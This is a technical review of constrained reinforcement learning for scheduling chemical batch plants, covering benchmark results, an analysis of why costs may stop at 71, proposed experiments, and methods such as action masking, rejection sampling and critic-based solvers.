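- CPO (constrained policy optimisation) solves a small quadratic programme at each update to find the nearby policy with the highest return among those within the budget.
- FOCOPS has the same aim but replaces the quadratic programme with a cheaper approximate formula.
- OnCRPO raises the reward while the cost is within the budget and switches to lowering the cost whenever it is not.
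- TRPOLag combines TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy, with a Lagrange multiplier.
- P3O adds a penalty for excess cost to PPO's objective and makes it heavier while the agent is over budget.
- DDPGLag trains a deterministic policy from a replay buffer, with TD3's techniques and a Lagrange multiplier.
- SACLag adds a Lagrange multiplier to SAC.
- SACPID also builds on SAC but sets the penalty with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that reacts to the present excess, its accumulation and its rate of change.

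DDPGLag and the two SAC variants are *off-policy*, meaning they reuse data from older versions of the policy. The other five learn only from the current policy's episodes. The budget was an average cost of 25 per episode. Ramanujam and colleagues tested each trained agent on 10 episodes.

| Algorithm | RTN reward | RTN cost | STN reward | STN cost | RTN training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
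| TRPOLag | −12.16 | 71 | −11.34 | 71 | 0.12 |
| CPO | −31.37 | 71 | −36.76 | 71 | 0.12 |
| P3O | −31.70 | 71 | −30.83 | 73 | 0.13 |
| OnCRPO | −33.04 | 71 | −37.01 | 71 | 0.12 |
| FOCOPS | −19.56 | 73 | – | 73 | 0.21 |
| SACLag | −14.70 | 80 | −14.70 | 81 | 0.35 |
| SACPID | −14.70 | 83 | −14.70 | 81 | 0.34 |
| DDPGLag | −47.76 | 84 | −10.38 | 84 | 0.26 |

The 10 test episodes probably provide no more information than one would. Nothing in this plant is random, so an agent that uses its mean action produces the same schedule every time. The whole-number costs suggest this happened, because an average over 10 different episodes would usually include a fraction. The table also doesn't show the spread between training runs, so small differences, such as −31 against −33, mean little.

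The first preprint, which covers five of the algorithms, names TRPOLag the best on the STN plant. But under its selection rule, the best algorithm is the one with the highest reward among those whose cost is within 25 of the lowest, which would be DDPGLag, with a reward of −10.38. The rule ignores the budget, so an algorithm can be ranked best with a cost almost three times the budget. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* cites the suite as finding that TRPOLag is the strongest algorithm overall. On the batch plants, TRPOLag had the best reward among the algorithms with the lowest cost, but it failed the test.

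### A reward near zero is not an idle plant

These rewards look like the result of doing almost nothing, but the printed reward formula implies otherwise. Let $D$ be the value of all demand at sales prices and $f$ the share of it that the plant delivers. Unmet demand costs 1.5 times its price. If $K$ is the total cost of utilities and raw materials, the reward over an episode is

$$R = fD - 1.5\,(1-f)\,D - K = (2.5f-1.5)\,D-K.$$

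Since $K$ is not negative, $f$ must be at least $0.6+R/(2.5D)$. No schedule can earn more than $D$, so $D$ is at least the optimum of 363.78. TRPOLag, with a reward of −12.16 in the RTN plant, therefore delivered at least 58.7% of demand by value. Even DDPGLag, with −47.76, delivered at least 54.7%. A plant that shipped nothing would receive a reward of −546 or lower.

An agent therefore gets a reward near zero when it meets about 60% of demand, because the revenue cancels the penalty for the unmet 40%. That is still a poor schedule, as the solver's results show, but the agents did run the plant. The calculation assumes that the code follows the printed reward formula. It also counts every tonne the simulator treats as sold, including any made from material that the simulator created by clipping an overdrawn stock.

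### Why do several algorithms stop at exactly 71?

Four algorithms had a cost of exactly 71 in the RTN plant, as did three in the STN plant, and none had a lower cost in either plant. If the algorithms had run out of training time, they would probably have stopped at different values. The shared minimum suggests that no policy can achieve a cost below 71 in this simulator.

#### A floor from the sanitisation penalty

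One possible floor is the unavoidable penalty for busy units, since even the lowest network output proposes a minimum batch.

Suppose task $i$ starts $N_i$ batches in an episode of $T$ periods. In each of the other $T-N_i$ periods, the agent proposes at least $V_i^{\min}$ and the plant runs nothing, so the absolute gap is at least $V_i^{\min}$. Each batch occupies its unit for $\tau_i$ periods, so $N_i$ cannot exceed $T/\tau_i$, rounded up. The cost of an episode therefore satisfies

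$$\sum_t C_t \;\ge\; \lambda_{\text{sanit}}\sum_i V_i^{\min}\left(T-\left\lceil \frac{T}{\tau_i}\right\rceil\right).$$

For example, suppose each of the three tasks has a minimum batch of 20 tonnes and takes three periods (invented numbers). Each can start at most 10 batches in 30 periods, so the simulator cancels at least 60 proposals, totalling at least 1,200 tonnes. Any coefficient $\lambda_{\text{sanit}}$ above about 0.021 per tonne then makes a budget of 25 unattainable. With a coefficient of about 0.059, the lowest possible budget would be 71.

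This floor may explain the reported 71, but that is only an inference. The paper gives neither the coefficient nor the minimum batches, and the formula can match almost any number if both are free to vary.

The results count against it. To reach this floor exactly, a policy must propose the minimum batch whenever its unit is busy, and the simulator must never trim its other proposals. An agent that always proposed minimum batches could do this, but all such agents would earn the same reward. The four algorithms at 71 earned between −33.04 and −12.16. Each would therefore have had to learn the exact minimum for busy units while choosing different sizes for free ones.

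The STN plant is a better test of whether the penalty explains the figure, because its six forbidden task-unit pairs also add to the gap in every period. If all minimum batches were equal and the penalty were the whole cost, a lowest possible cost of 71 in the RTN plant would imply one of at least 213 in the STN plant. But the lowest reported cost is 71 in both. The penalty can therefore explain the figure only if the code gives forbidden pairs a batch range of zero or leaves them out of the penalty.

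#### A floor from batches the agent cannot prevent

The other possible floor is broken stock limits. The agent cannot propose to idle, so it cannot stop a batch that the stocks and the unit allow, even if the receiving tank is full.

Suppose a product tank starts empty, holds at most 100 tonnes, receives a minimum batch of 20 tonnes every period and ships 15. Over 30 periods, the stock rises by 5 tonnes per period, reaches the limit after 20 and exceeds it in each of the remaining 10. Every policy then violates the limit in at least 10 periods, while a solver that can leave the reactor empty never does.

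This explanation fits the table better. Violations are counted in whole numbers, and the two plants are physically the same, so they would have the same floor. An overflow also adds 1 to the cost no matter how many tonnes spill, so policies with different batch sizes and different rewards can have the same count. This too is an inference, because the paper does not report the four cost terms separately for the trained agents.

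The two SAC variants earned exactly −14.70 in both plants, which suggests that they ran the same batches each time. The same batches would break the same limits, so only the sanitisation penalty could explain their different costs of 80, 81 and 83. Action aliasing would produce this pattern, because different proposals can be corrected to the same schedule but receive different penalties. If so, the penalty coefficient was not zero, and the penalty added at least a few units to these costs.

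#### What an unattainable budget does to training

Whatever its source, a cost floor above the budget would also lower the rewards. OnCRPO optimises the reward only while the cost is within the budget, so if the cost never falls below 71, all its updates go toward lowering the cost. CPO has a similar problem because its quadratic programme has no solution when every nearby policy is over budget. The usual fallback is a step that only lowers the cost. TRPOLag always gives the reward some weight, but less as its multiplier rises.

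The rewards follow this pattern. OnCRPO and CPO earned between −31 and −37 in the two plants, and TRPOLag earned about −12. On the inventory problem, where all algorithms reached zero cost, OnCRPO did best and TRPOLag came third. However, the same pattern would appear if the budget were attainable but training ended before any algorithm reached it.

### Short training, late rewards and a broken-up feasible set

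Ramanujam and colleagues do not consider a floor. They describe learning in both plants as slow and attribute this to the yes-or-no choice of whether to use equipment, limits that connect one period with later ones, and the combinations of tasks. Agents did much better on other problems in the suite that share several of these difficulties.

The table shows the best reward among algorithms that met the budget of 25, with training times for all eight algorithms.

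| Problem | Solver's optimum | Best reward within the budget | Shortfall | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor maintenance, no random failures | −1,222 | −1,273 (TRPOLag) | 4% | 0.56–4.02 |
| Generators on one network node | −197,258 | −218,334 (TRPOLag) | 11% | 3.71–9.18 |
| Power-system expansion | −268 | −298 (OnCRPO) | 11% | 0.31–1.11 |
| Grid batteries | −54,173 | −68,691 (SACLag) | 27% | 0.84–2.70 |
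| Inventory | 11,266 | 7,599 (OnCRPO) | 33% | 0.82–3.07 |
| Blending | 1,800 | none | – | 1.11–3.62 |
| RTN plant | 364 | none | – | 0.12–0.35 |
| STN plant | 364 | none | – | 0.13–0.36 |

The batch plants had the shortest training, between 7 and 22 minutes on a cloud machine with four virtual processors and one NVIDIA T4 graphics card. Longer training might well have raised the rewards. But training time is a poor measure of how much simulated experience an agent trained on, because it also depends on how fast each simulator runs. OnCRPO came within 11% of the optimum on power-system expansion after 19 minutes, while no algorithm met the budget on blending after more than an hour.

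Late rewards also make learning harder. A batch incurs utility costs at once but brings in revenue only after later tasks have turned it into a product and the plant has shipped it. Johnn and colleagues trained agents with even later rewards, giving them nothing until the end of a 10-step episode and then a reward equal to the amount of finished product. The plant had two machines, five tasks and random starting stocks of intermediates, and the agents still found the optimum in most of the small test cases. Their scheduling problem was easier in other ways, because each batch had a fixed size and took one step, and a machine could stay idle. Late rewards therefore need not prevent learning, though they may do more harm over 30 periods than over 10.

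The broken-up feasible set is not a sufficient explanation either, because the generator and maintenance problems also contain yes-or-no decisions, so their feasible sets are also in separate pieces. One difference is that in those problems the network has a separate output for each yes-or-no decision. The agent can switch a generator off by moving one output across a threshold, but in the batch plants no output leaves a free reactor idle.

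### Which experiment would separate these explanations?

An engineer could first run a few fixed policies, which need no training, through the simulator, such as always proposing the minimum batch or always the maximum, and record the four cost terms separately. Suppose the minimum-batch policy has a total cost of 71. Forced batches are the likely cause if broken stock limits account for all of it, and the penalty is the likely cause if the correction gap accounts for most of it.

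Gurobi could then be used to check whether there is a cost that no agent can get below. Its model would need an extra rule that every task must start whenever its unit is free and there is enough stock for a minimum batch. If the lowest possible cost under this rule is 71, no learning algorithm can do better. The same model would give the highest reward available to an agent that cannot idle. If that reward is far below 364, comparing the agents with the original optimum is unfair to them.

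Four training runs per algorithm, or more to average out chance, could show whether the action format keeps the cost from falling below 71 or the training was too short. Half of the runs would use the present action format, and half would add an on/off output for each task that can set the proposed batch to exactly zero. Within each half, one run would use the present number of episodes and the other ten times as many. If only the on/off output brings the cost below 71, the action format was the obstacle. If longer training with the present format does so, 71 was not a floor.

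Setting the minimum batch to zero would be a worse test than the on/off output, because it would both let the agent propose zero for a busy unit and remove the gaps in the feasible set. The on/off output makes only the first change, since a batch must still be either zero or at least the minimum. If the agents still perform poorly with this output and long training, shortening the processing times would show how much the delay in rewards matters.

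### A reorder rule that beats every agent

The inventory problem shows that an agent can respect every limit and still plan poorly. Goods move from two raw-material suppliers through three producers, two distributors and one retailer to a market. The agent decides how much to order on each of eleven routes for 30 days. All eight algorithms reached zero constraint violations, but their rewards ranged from 7,599 for OnCRPO down to −14,387 for SACLag.

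Ramanujam and colleagues compared them with two textbook rules. Under an $(r,Q)$ rule, a site orders a fixed quantity $Q$ whenever its stock, including goods on order, falls to $r$ or below. Under an $(s,S)$ rule, it orders enough to bring the stock up to $S$ whenever it falls to $s$ or below. With both triggers set to at least 20, the rules had these results:

| Planner | Reward | Below the optimum |
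|---|---|---|
| Solver | 11,266 | – |
| $(r,Q)$ rule | 10,949 | 3% |
| $(s,S)$ rule | 7,610 | 32% |
| OnCRPO | 7,599 | 33% |
| CPO | 7,303 | 35% |
| TRPOLag | 7,198 | 36% |
| SACPID | 5,556 | 51% |

The $(r,Q)$ rule earned 44% more than the best agent. The comparison includes rewards for the two rules but not their constraint violations, so it doesn't establish that they respected every limit as the agents did. But a rule with a couple of numbers per route is far easier to tune and explain than a neural network. The first preprint still lists inventory among the problems on which agents perform reasonably, because it defines reasonable performance as a reward within 35% of the optimum with low constraint violations.

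The batch plants have no such baseline, so it is impossible to tell whether the agents' schedules are worse than what a plant operator would produce by hand. A simple baseline might run each task at the size the next deliveries require.

### High rewards from broken limits

In the maintenance problem, TRPOLag came within 4% of the optimum at a cost of 19.85. OnCRPO and CPO earned nearly as much reward but slightly exceeded the cost budget, with costs of 25.56 and 29.59. In the version with random failures, both TRPOLag and CPO stayed within the budget. TRPOLag earned a reward of −1,217 at a cost of 21.35, and CPO earned −1,240 at a cost of 7.88.

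SACLag and SACPID earned −274 in the version without random failures, almost 950 better than the solver. But they also had a cost of 11,461 and the most unmet demand and missed maintenance of all the algorithms. The solver has to respect the demand and maintenance limits, so a reward above its optimum indicates violations rather than better scheduling.

In the air separation problem, rewards were 11% to 26% below the optimum, and the first preprint lists the problem among those with reasonable performance. But costs ranged from 11,748 to 28,864, and the journal version concludes that current algorithms have trouble finding good feasible schedules for it. These costs grow with the amount of overflow or shortage, while costs in the batch plants depend mostly on the number of events, so a budget of 25 is not equally strict in all nine problems.

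#### Tiny flows in the blending plant

The blending case is small, with two raw streams, four blenders, two products and six periods. The solver earned 1,800. Six algorithms earned almost nothing and had constraint-violation costs of 180 or more. SACLag earned 524 and SACPID earned 225, but both had constraint-violation costs above 33,000.

For CPO, OnCRPO and TRPOLag, violations of the stock limits fell to zero during training, but violations of the rule against simultaneous inflow and outflow rose and stayed high. Ramanujam and colleagues interpret the low rewards as agents learning to take no action, but a blender with no flow cannot break that rule. The agents more likely proposed tiny flows in both directions, and the correction removed the outflows.

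The correction cannot be the only reason for the poor results, because the first preprint also tested five algorithms without correcting the flows, and four of them (CPO, OnCRPO, P3O and TRPOLag) still earned rewards below 0.25. The fifth, DDPGLag, earned 1,800, the same as the solver, but at a cost of 67,750. When offending flows were replaced with zero, P3O met the budget with a cost of 20, but its reward was zero.

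### Results on other batch plants

No later study appears to have repeated the experiments on the two batch plants, so the best comparison is with agents trained on similar plants. The strongest numerical results come from agents, such as those of Johnn and colleagues, that choose only which task to run while the batch sizes are fixed.

The form of the action also affected performance in Johnn and colleagues' experiments. In their main design, the machines take turns, and each picks one task after seeing what the others have chosen. Johnn and colleagues compared this with a single agent that picks a combination of tasks for all machines at once. In the example plant, the network needs 6 outputs when machines take turns and 12 when it scores every combination. The turn-taking agents did significantly better.

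*Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Strategy with a Parameterized Agent for Online Scheduling* (Rangel-Martinez and Ricardez-Sandoval, 2025) comes closer to the problem of continuous batch sizes. Its agent schedules a state-task network and can make several discrete and continuous decisions in each period. Training used PPO and included both *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge of the plant, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from random variation. An earlier conference abstract, *Scheduling of State Task Network Under Uncertainty* (Ricardez-Sandoval and Rangel Martinez, 2024), gives the long computing times of stochastic optimisation as the reason for the approach.

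The agent's network is recurrent, meaning that it carries information forward from earlier periods. This helps when current readings omit something relevant, such as whether a reactor has been running slower than usual. In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling Processes Under Uncertainty in Chemical Engineering Facilities*, Rangel-Martinez (2025) compares this approach with agents that treat the current observation as complete, and finds that agents with memory perform better. He also compares the agents with optimisation solvers and concludes that the agents can respond reliably to disturbances within a short time. The University of Waterloo's *Smart tech for real-time industrial planning* says the tests covered two industrial plants. The thesis presents them as case studies of state-task networks, so they were probably simulations.

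These studies support using learned schedulers under uncertainty, but they do not test action sanitisation as used in the batch plants. The state-task agent masks its discrete choices, so we cannot credit its success to correcting actions after the agent proposes them.

*Research on Dynamic Scheduling of Multi-line Polyolefin Production* (Tao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules several production lines for plastics such as polyethylene. In case studies based on real industrial data, the agent produced valid schedules and adapted better to changing prices than the comparison methods. Masking also made training converge faster.

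## Can an agent be built so that its proposals need no correction?

An agent that picks its actions from a list can be built so that its proposals need no correction, and many scheduling agents already work this way. If the agent chooses continuous batch sizes, two changes to the network's outputs are enough for a single task. When several tasks draw on one tank, the methods meant to avoid correction need extra computation or favour some tasks over others, and some still need a corrector for proposals that break plant limits.

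### Removing forbidden choices before the draw

*Masking* removes forbidden options before the agent chooses. The network gives each option a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. A mask sets the score of every forbidden option to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose tasks A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and task A needs a reactor that is already in use. The mask removes A, so B rises to 0.6 and C to 0.4. The agent cannot propose A, so there is no correction gap and no aliasing. The designer only needs a yes-or-no answer to whether each option is allowed.

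Müller, Grumbach and Sabatelli (2024), in *Smaller Batches, Bigger Gains?*, used a mask to schedule a simulation of a real production line for household appliances. One station makes eight types of pre-product in batches, and a buffer of limited size feeds them to four assembly stations. The agent picks the type of the next batch. The mask removes every type that the week's plan no longer needs, and early in training a stricter mask leaves only the three most urgent types. In their experience, masking shortened training and made it more likely to succeed. But this mask mostly removes useless choices. It doesn't stop the assembly stations from running out of parts, so the agent has to learn from the reward how to keep them supplied.

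Müller and colleagues tested uniform batch sizes from 10 to 100 products, with ten training runs for each size. Smaller batches gave better schedules but took longer to learn. Median setup effort fell from 275 with batches of 100 to 192 with batches of 20, while median training time rose from 640,000 steps with batches of 70 to 3.1 million with batches of 20. With batches of 10, no run succeeded under the standard training programme. With batches of 100, only one of the ten runs found a plan that never left an assembly station waiting.

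A chemical plant could also give its agent a short list of options, such as idle, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tonnes, and mask any batch size that the stock cannot supply. With five options for each of ten tasks, however, there are almost 10 million combinations. The agent can avoid listing them by choosing for one task at a time, as Johnn and colleagues' machines do. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for the Dynamic Inventory Routing Problem* (2025) instead has its PPO benchmark output continuous delivery quantities, because even modest problems have exponentially many feasible actions. These quantities can again need correction. If the agent sends a customer more than the customer can store, the simulator discards the excess at no cost.

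### Masks for continuous actions

For continuous actions, a mask has to confine a probability distribution to a region. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) develops three ways to do this when the region is convex.

The *ray mask* shrinks the whole output range towards a central point $c$ of the feasible set until it fits:

$$y = c+\frac{\lambda_{\mathcal F}(a)}{\lambda_{\mathcal A}(a)}\,(a-c).$$

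Here $a$ is the network's output and $y$ is the executed action. $\lambda_{\mathcal F}(a)$ is the distance from $c$ to the edge of the feasible set in the direction of $a$, and $\lambda_{\mathcal A}(a)$ is the distance from $c$ to the edge of the output range in the same direction.

Without minimum batches, the two tasks that share 60 tonnes of stock have a feasible triangle centred on 20 and 20 tonnes. The agent can output 0 to 100 tonnes for each task. The ray mask changes an output of 50 and 30 to about 25.6 and 21.9, and an output of 60 and 40 to about 26.7 and 23.3. Projection would turn both into 40 and 20. The ray mask gives every output its own executed action, so there is no aliasing. But it also moves outputs that were already feasible, so 30 and 20 becomes 22.5 and 20, and the agent uses all 60 tonnes only if its output is at the edge of its range.

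The *generator mask* requires the feasible set to be a *zonotope*, a symmetric shape built by adding line segments. The network outputs a vector $a$ with one number between −1 and 1 for each segment, and the executed action is $y=c+Ga$, where $c$ is the shape's center and the columns of $G$ describe the segments. This calculation is very fast. There are usually more segments than action dimensions, so different outputs can again produce the same action. This overlap is less harmful than the overlap projection causes, because the agent can always reach a different feasible action with a small change to its output. The triangle in the example isn't symmetric, so the designer would have to fit a smaller zonotope inside it and give up some feasible batches.

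The *distributional mask* leaves the shape of the policy's distribution alone and sets its density to zero outside the feasible set:

$$\pi^{\mathcal F}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\int_{\mathcal F}\pi(a'\mid s)\,da'}\qquad\text{for } a\in\mathcal F.$$

For one batch between 20 and 50 tonnes, the integral is the probability that an unrestricted draw lands in that range. The integral has no simple formula in several dimensions. Stolz and colleagues draw samples with a random walk inside the set, and the length of the walk grows with the cube of the number of actions. They also treat the integral as a constant when they update the policy, which introduces a bias.

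| Mask | What it must know about the feasible set | Computing time on a walking robot, relative to plain PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | A centre, and the distance to the edge in any direction | 2.7 times |
| Generator | A zonotope with a fixed number of segments | 1.6 times |
| Distributional | Where any straight line enters and leaves the set | about 170 times |

The tests covered four control tasks, with ten training runs per method, and included random replacement for comparison. On a task where a point must reach a goal behind an obstacle, the generator mask scored 18.6, the distributional mask −13.7, the ray mask −20.5 and random replacement −60.2. On two quadrotor tasks, the masks did about as well as replacement. On the walking robot, where a limit on total power rules out 92% of the output range, the ray mask scored 1,942, the generator mask 1,444 and replacement 235. The generator mask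 needed 36 outputs to control the robot's six joints, which probably made learning harder.

None of these tasks has a constraint like a minimum batch size, which can split the permitted actions into separate regions. Stolz and colleagues acknowledge that convex sets may not suffice in such cases, and they suggest combining discrete and continuous decisions.

### A fraction of the batch that fits

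For one task, that combination is simple. Suppose the stock can feed 50 tonnes and the vessel needs at least 20. The network gets two outputs. A run-or-idle decision $z$ is 1 or 0, and a fraction $u$ lies between 0 and 1. The batch is

$$b = z\,\left[V^{\min}+u\,\left(b^{\max}-V^{\min}\right)\right],$$

where $b^{\max}$ is the largest batch that the stock and the vessel allow. With $b^{\max}=50$, a fraction of 0 gives 20 tonnes, 0.5 gives 35 and 1 gives 50. If the unit is busy or the stock cannot feed 20 tonnes, a mask removes the option to run.

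Each fraction the network outputs now gives a different batch size, whereas under clipping five-eighths of the output range gave the same 50-tonne batch. If 30 tonnes would be best, an agent that runs 50 gets a better result as soon as it tries 49. The agent can also idle, unlike those in the batch plants of Ramanujam and colleagues, so it never has to overfill a tank or incur a penalty for choosing a busy reactor.

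In *The use of continuous action representations to scale deep reinforcement learning*, Vanvuchelen, De Moor and Boute (2023) apply a related idea to inventory control. A mapping function turns the network's continuous outputs into feasible whole-number orders.

Some details decide whether the mapping works as intended. When the agent idles, $u$ has no effect, so its random value should not influence the update. The log-probability of the whole decision takes care of this:

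$$\log\pi(z,u\mid s)=\log p(z\mid s)+z\,\log q(u\mid s).$$

The second term vanishes when $z=0$. The distribution $q$ must also produce only values between 0 and 1 without clipping, as a beta distribution does. If the designer draws $u$ from a normal distribution and clips it, every draw above 1 gives 50 tonnes and aliasing returns.

The mapping also changes what the network has to learn. A 35-tonne batch corresponds to $u=0.5$ when the stock can feed 50 tonnes and to about 0.19 when it can feed 100. An agent that should always run 35 tonnes therefore has to adjust its output whenever the stock changes. Including $b^{\max}$ in the observation should make this easier.

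### What remains hard when tasks share stock

Setting each task's size as a separate fraction of its maximum doesn't prevent two tasks from overdrawing a shared tank. If the tank contains 60 tonnes and each task can use up to 60, setting both fractions to 1 requires 120 tonnes.

One solution is to set the batch sizes one at a time and recalculate the allowed range after each. With minimum batches of 15 tonnes, task 1 may run 15 to 60 tonnes, and task 2 may then run from 15 tonnes up to whatever is left. Every feasible pair remains possible, but the order affects exploration. Suppose the fractions are uniformly random at the start of training and each task runs whenever it can. Task 1 then averages 37.5 tonnes. In a third of cases it leaves too little for task 2 to run, so task 2 averages only 15 tonnes.

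A better design first decides which tasks run and reserves their minimum batches. If both run, task 1 may take 15 to 45 tonnes, which always leaves at least 15 for task 2. The average batch becomes 30 tonnes for task 1 and 22.5 tonnes for task 2. Some preference for task 1 remains, and the number of tonnes that task 2's fraction represents still depends on task 1's batch.

When only one input is scarce, the designer can remove the preference altogether. After reserving 15 tonnes for each task, 30 tonnes remain. One of the agent's outputs sets how much of the remainder to use, and another sets how to split it between the tasks. To run 40 and 20 tonnes, the agent uses all 30 and gives five-sixths to task 1.

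This gets complicated when the tasks share several inputs and also deliver into tanks with limited room, because a split that suits one tank may break the limit of another. Once the agent has decided which tasks run, though, the feasible batch sizes form a single convex set, so a ray mask could handle all the limits together. The software still has to rule out the on/off patterns whose minimum batches don't fit together. Markgraf and colleagues describe a more general difficulty with such methods. Mapping into a feasible set or sampling from it often requires quick access to the set's centre or boundary, whereas projection works directly with the formulas for the limits.

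### Drawing again until a proposal fits

Another method needs only a check that accepts or rejects a proposal. Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, call theirs ARAM. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a proposal from the ordinary, unrestricted policy.
2. Check it against the limits.
3. If it breaks one, store an invented experience in which the state stays the same, the reward is zero and the agent pays a fixed penalty $K$. Then draw again.
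4. If it breaks none, execute it and store the real experience, with its reward and no penalty.
5. Update the policy and the critic on a mixture of real and invented experiences. At first a fifth of them are invented, and this share shrinks as training goes on.

The accepted proposals follow exactly the same distribution as under the distributional mask, but sampling them requires no integral or random walk. The drawback is the number of draws, which averages one divided by the probability of acceptance. Suppose the cap is 50 tonnes and the policy draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 tonnes. With a mean of 50 tonnes, it takes two draws on average to get an accepted proposal. With a mean of 60 it takes 44, and with a mean of 70 about 31,600. The penalty is meant to prevent this by moving the policy towards proposals that pass.

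#### How this differs from a sanitisation penalty

With a sanitisation penalty, a proposed 90-tonne batch that is cut to 50 tonnes still earns the profit of a 50-tonne batch, minus the penalty. In ARAM, the same proposal earns no profit because the plant never runs it. The critic learns that the proposal has no effect and incurs a penalty of $K$. Generating this experience also requires no simulator run.

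But $K$ is constant, so, like other constant penalties, it gives the agent little guidance far from the limit.

ARAM's critic also estimates reward and penalty separately, and the policy takes their relative weights as an input, so one training run covers all weights. Hung and colleagues test with weights of 0.9 on reward and 0.1 on the penalty. When they instead trained separate agents with fixed weights on two robots, none combined high reward with a high share of valid proposals.

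They prove that the invented experiences leave the best policy unchanged. An agent that keeps making a forbidden proposal stays in the same state forever and incurs a penalty of $K$ each time, whereas any feasible action earns a nonnegative reward and can lead to nothing worse. The argument assumes that rewards are never negative. In a batch plant, an hour of utility costs without sales has a negative reward, and the agent could favor a forbidden proposal as a way to postpone that loss for a small penalty. The designer would first need to rescale the rewards so that none are negative.

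Minimum batch sizes cause a more basic problem. Redrawing does not require a convex feasible set, but no draw lands exactly on zero. When two reactors are free, redrawing would therefore always start both, as uniform random replacement would. If one reactor is busy, its only feasible batch is zero, and the software would redraw forever. A separate run-or-idle decision with a mask solves this, and redrawing then handles only the batch sizes.

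#### Tests on networks and bicycles

Hung and colleagues used five robot tasks and three allocation tasks, with five training runs each. The allocation tasks have linear limits like those on shared stock. In one, nine flows of data share eight links with a capacity of 50 each. In the other two, the agent distributes 90 bikes over three stations or 150 over five, with room for 40 at each. The total may be off by up to five bikes, so the feasible set has some volume.

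The table shows the share of raw proposals that stayed within the limits after training. The two penalised agents learn from their proposals, receive a penalty for breaking limits, and rely on projection to correct them.

| Method | Data network | 90 bikes | 150 bikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG with projection and penalty | 0% | 25% | 13% |
| SAC with projection and penalty | 4% | 28% | 31% |
| FOCOPS with projection | 46% | 45% | 16% |
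| Frank-Wolfe | 92% | 73% | 84% |
| FlowPG (generative policy) | 98% | 59% | 68% |
| ARAM | 94% | 72% | 77% |

ARAM had the best returns overall, and the two penalised agents did poorly on the allocation tasks. These results qualify Kasaura and colleagues' advice, based on robot tests, to start with SAC and a critic trained on proposals. FOCOPS, one of the algorithms that failed on the batch plants, had a return of 6,800 on the data network, compared with 13,200 for ARAM. The difference was smaller on the bike tasks, where FOCOPS had returns of −1,930 and −16,100 and ARAM had −1,650 and −15,100.

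In most cases, ARAM solved between a hundredth and a hundred-thousandth as many quadratic programmes as the other methods. On four robot tasks, it took 45 to 64 seconds to make a million decisions, while the penalised agents took 71 to 303 seconds. As with projection, the difference matters mainly during training.

Even so, about a quarter of ARAM's raw proposals on the bike tasks broke a limit. Hung and colleagues therefore added a projection to every method during testing.

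### Networks and layers that produce feasible actions

FlowPG, which Brahmanage and colleagues published in 2023, trains a network to map a simple region onto the feasible actions of each state before the agent's training begins. The network is a *normalising flow*, which computes an invertible transformation. The policy picks a point in the simple region, and the flow turns it into an action. Because the transformation is invertible, different points give different actions, and the gradient does not vanish as it can when a projection corrects the actions.

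In the table's tests with linear limits, FlowPG had the highest share of valid proposals on the data network, but its share fell to 59% and 68% on the bike tasks. It sends every invalid action to a quadratic programme for correction, so its guarantee of valid actions comes from that correction.

Such a flow is poorly suited to minimum batch sizes. A continuous transformation maps a connected region to another connected region, so the flow cannot produce both zero and batches of 20 to 50 tonnes without also producing sizes in between. As with redrawing, the agent would have to decide separately which tasks run.

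An optimisation problem can also serve as the whole policy. In *Optimization Solution Functions as Deterministic Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the action is the solution of a planning problem whose cost coefficients the algorithm learns from recorded data. In one of the paper's cases, a supply chain with four nodes, eight links and a 20-step horizon, the learned coefficients represent uncertain holding costs, while known quantities such as prices enter the problem directly. Every action satisfies the limits that the designer writes into the problem, whatever the coefficients are, so the agent only has to learn which feasible action to choose.

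### Letting a solver pick from the critic's estimates

The critic already estimates the value of each action, so a solver can search for the feasible action with the highest estimate. This is possible because many critics consist of simple units that output either a weighted sum of their inputs or zero, whichever is larger. For a unit with weighted sum $q$, the solver uses two nonnegative variables $x$ and $v$ and a yes-or-no variable $\zeta$:

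$$x-v=q,\qquad \zeta=1\Rightarrow x=0,\qquad \zeta=0\Rightarrow v=0.$$

Then $x$ equals $\max(0,q)$. Repeating this for every unit turns the critic into a mixed-integer linear programme, and the designer adds the plant's limits to it.

A simple critic might value a batch of $b$ tonnes at $b-2\max(0,b-30)$, where $b$ must be zero or between 20 and 50. Its estimate is 20 for a 20-tonne batch, 30 for 30 tonnes, 10 for 50 tonnes and zero for idling, so the solver picks 30 tonnes. If there is only enough stock for 25 tonnes, it picks 25, and if there is only enough for 14, it idles. The gap between 0 and 20 needs no special treatment, and two tasks that share a tank need only one more constraint. *CAQL* introduced this kind of search for continuous actions in 2019.

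#### Generators and a battery

In *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Shengren, Vergara and colleagues (2023) schedule three generators and a battery, alongside solar panels and a weak grid connection. Supply must equal demand in every hour. During training, a policy network explores and is penalised for any imbalance. They then discard this network. In operation, a solver finds the action with the highest critic value among those that satisfy the power balance and the limits on how fast generators can change their output.

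They compared it with three other algorithms on 30 days the agents had not seen. They measured error as the extra cost relative to an optimum with perfect forecasts.

| Method | Error | Imbalance (MW) | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver with critic | 13.7% | 0 | 17 |
| TD3 | 31.5% | 0.06 | 4.9 |
| DDPG | 47.3% | 0.14 | 4.3 |
| PPO | 52.4% | 0.15 | 4.3 |

The computing times cover the test set. Even if they were averages per day, the solver would need only about 0.7 seconds per hourly decision. The cost comparison is less conclusive, because the other three algorithms ran without correction. A TD3 agent with a projection onto the power balance would also have had no imbalance, and the experiment doesn't show how much more it would have cost.

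The problem as printed also leaves out the limits on the battery's stored energy, which correspond to a tank's stock limits. These limits are linear, so a designer could easily add them. A follow-up, *A Constraint Enforcement Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Optimal Energy Storage Systems* (2023), extends the approach to critics trained with DDPG and TD3.

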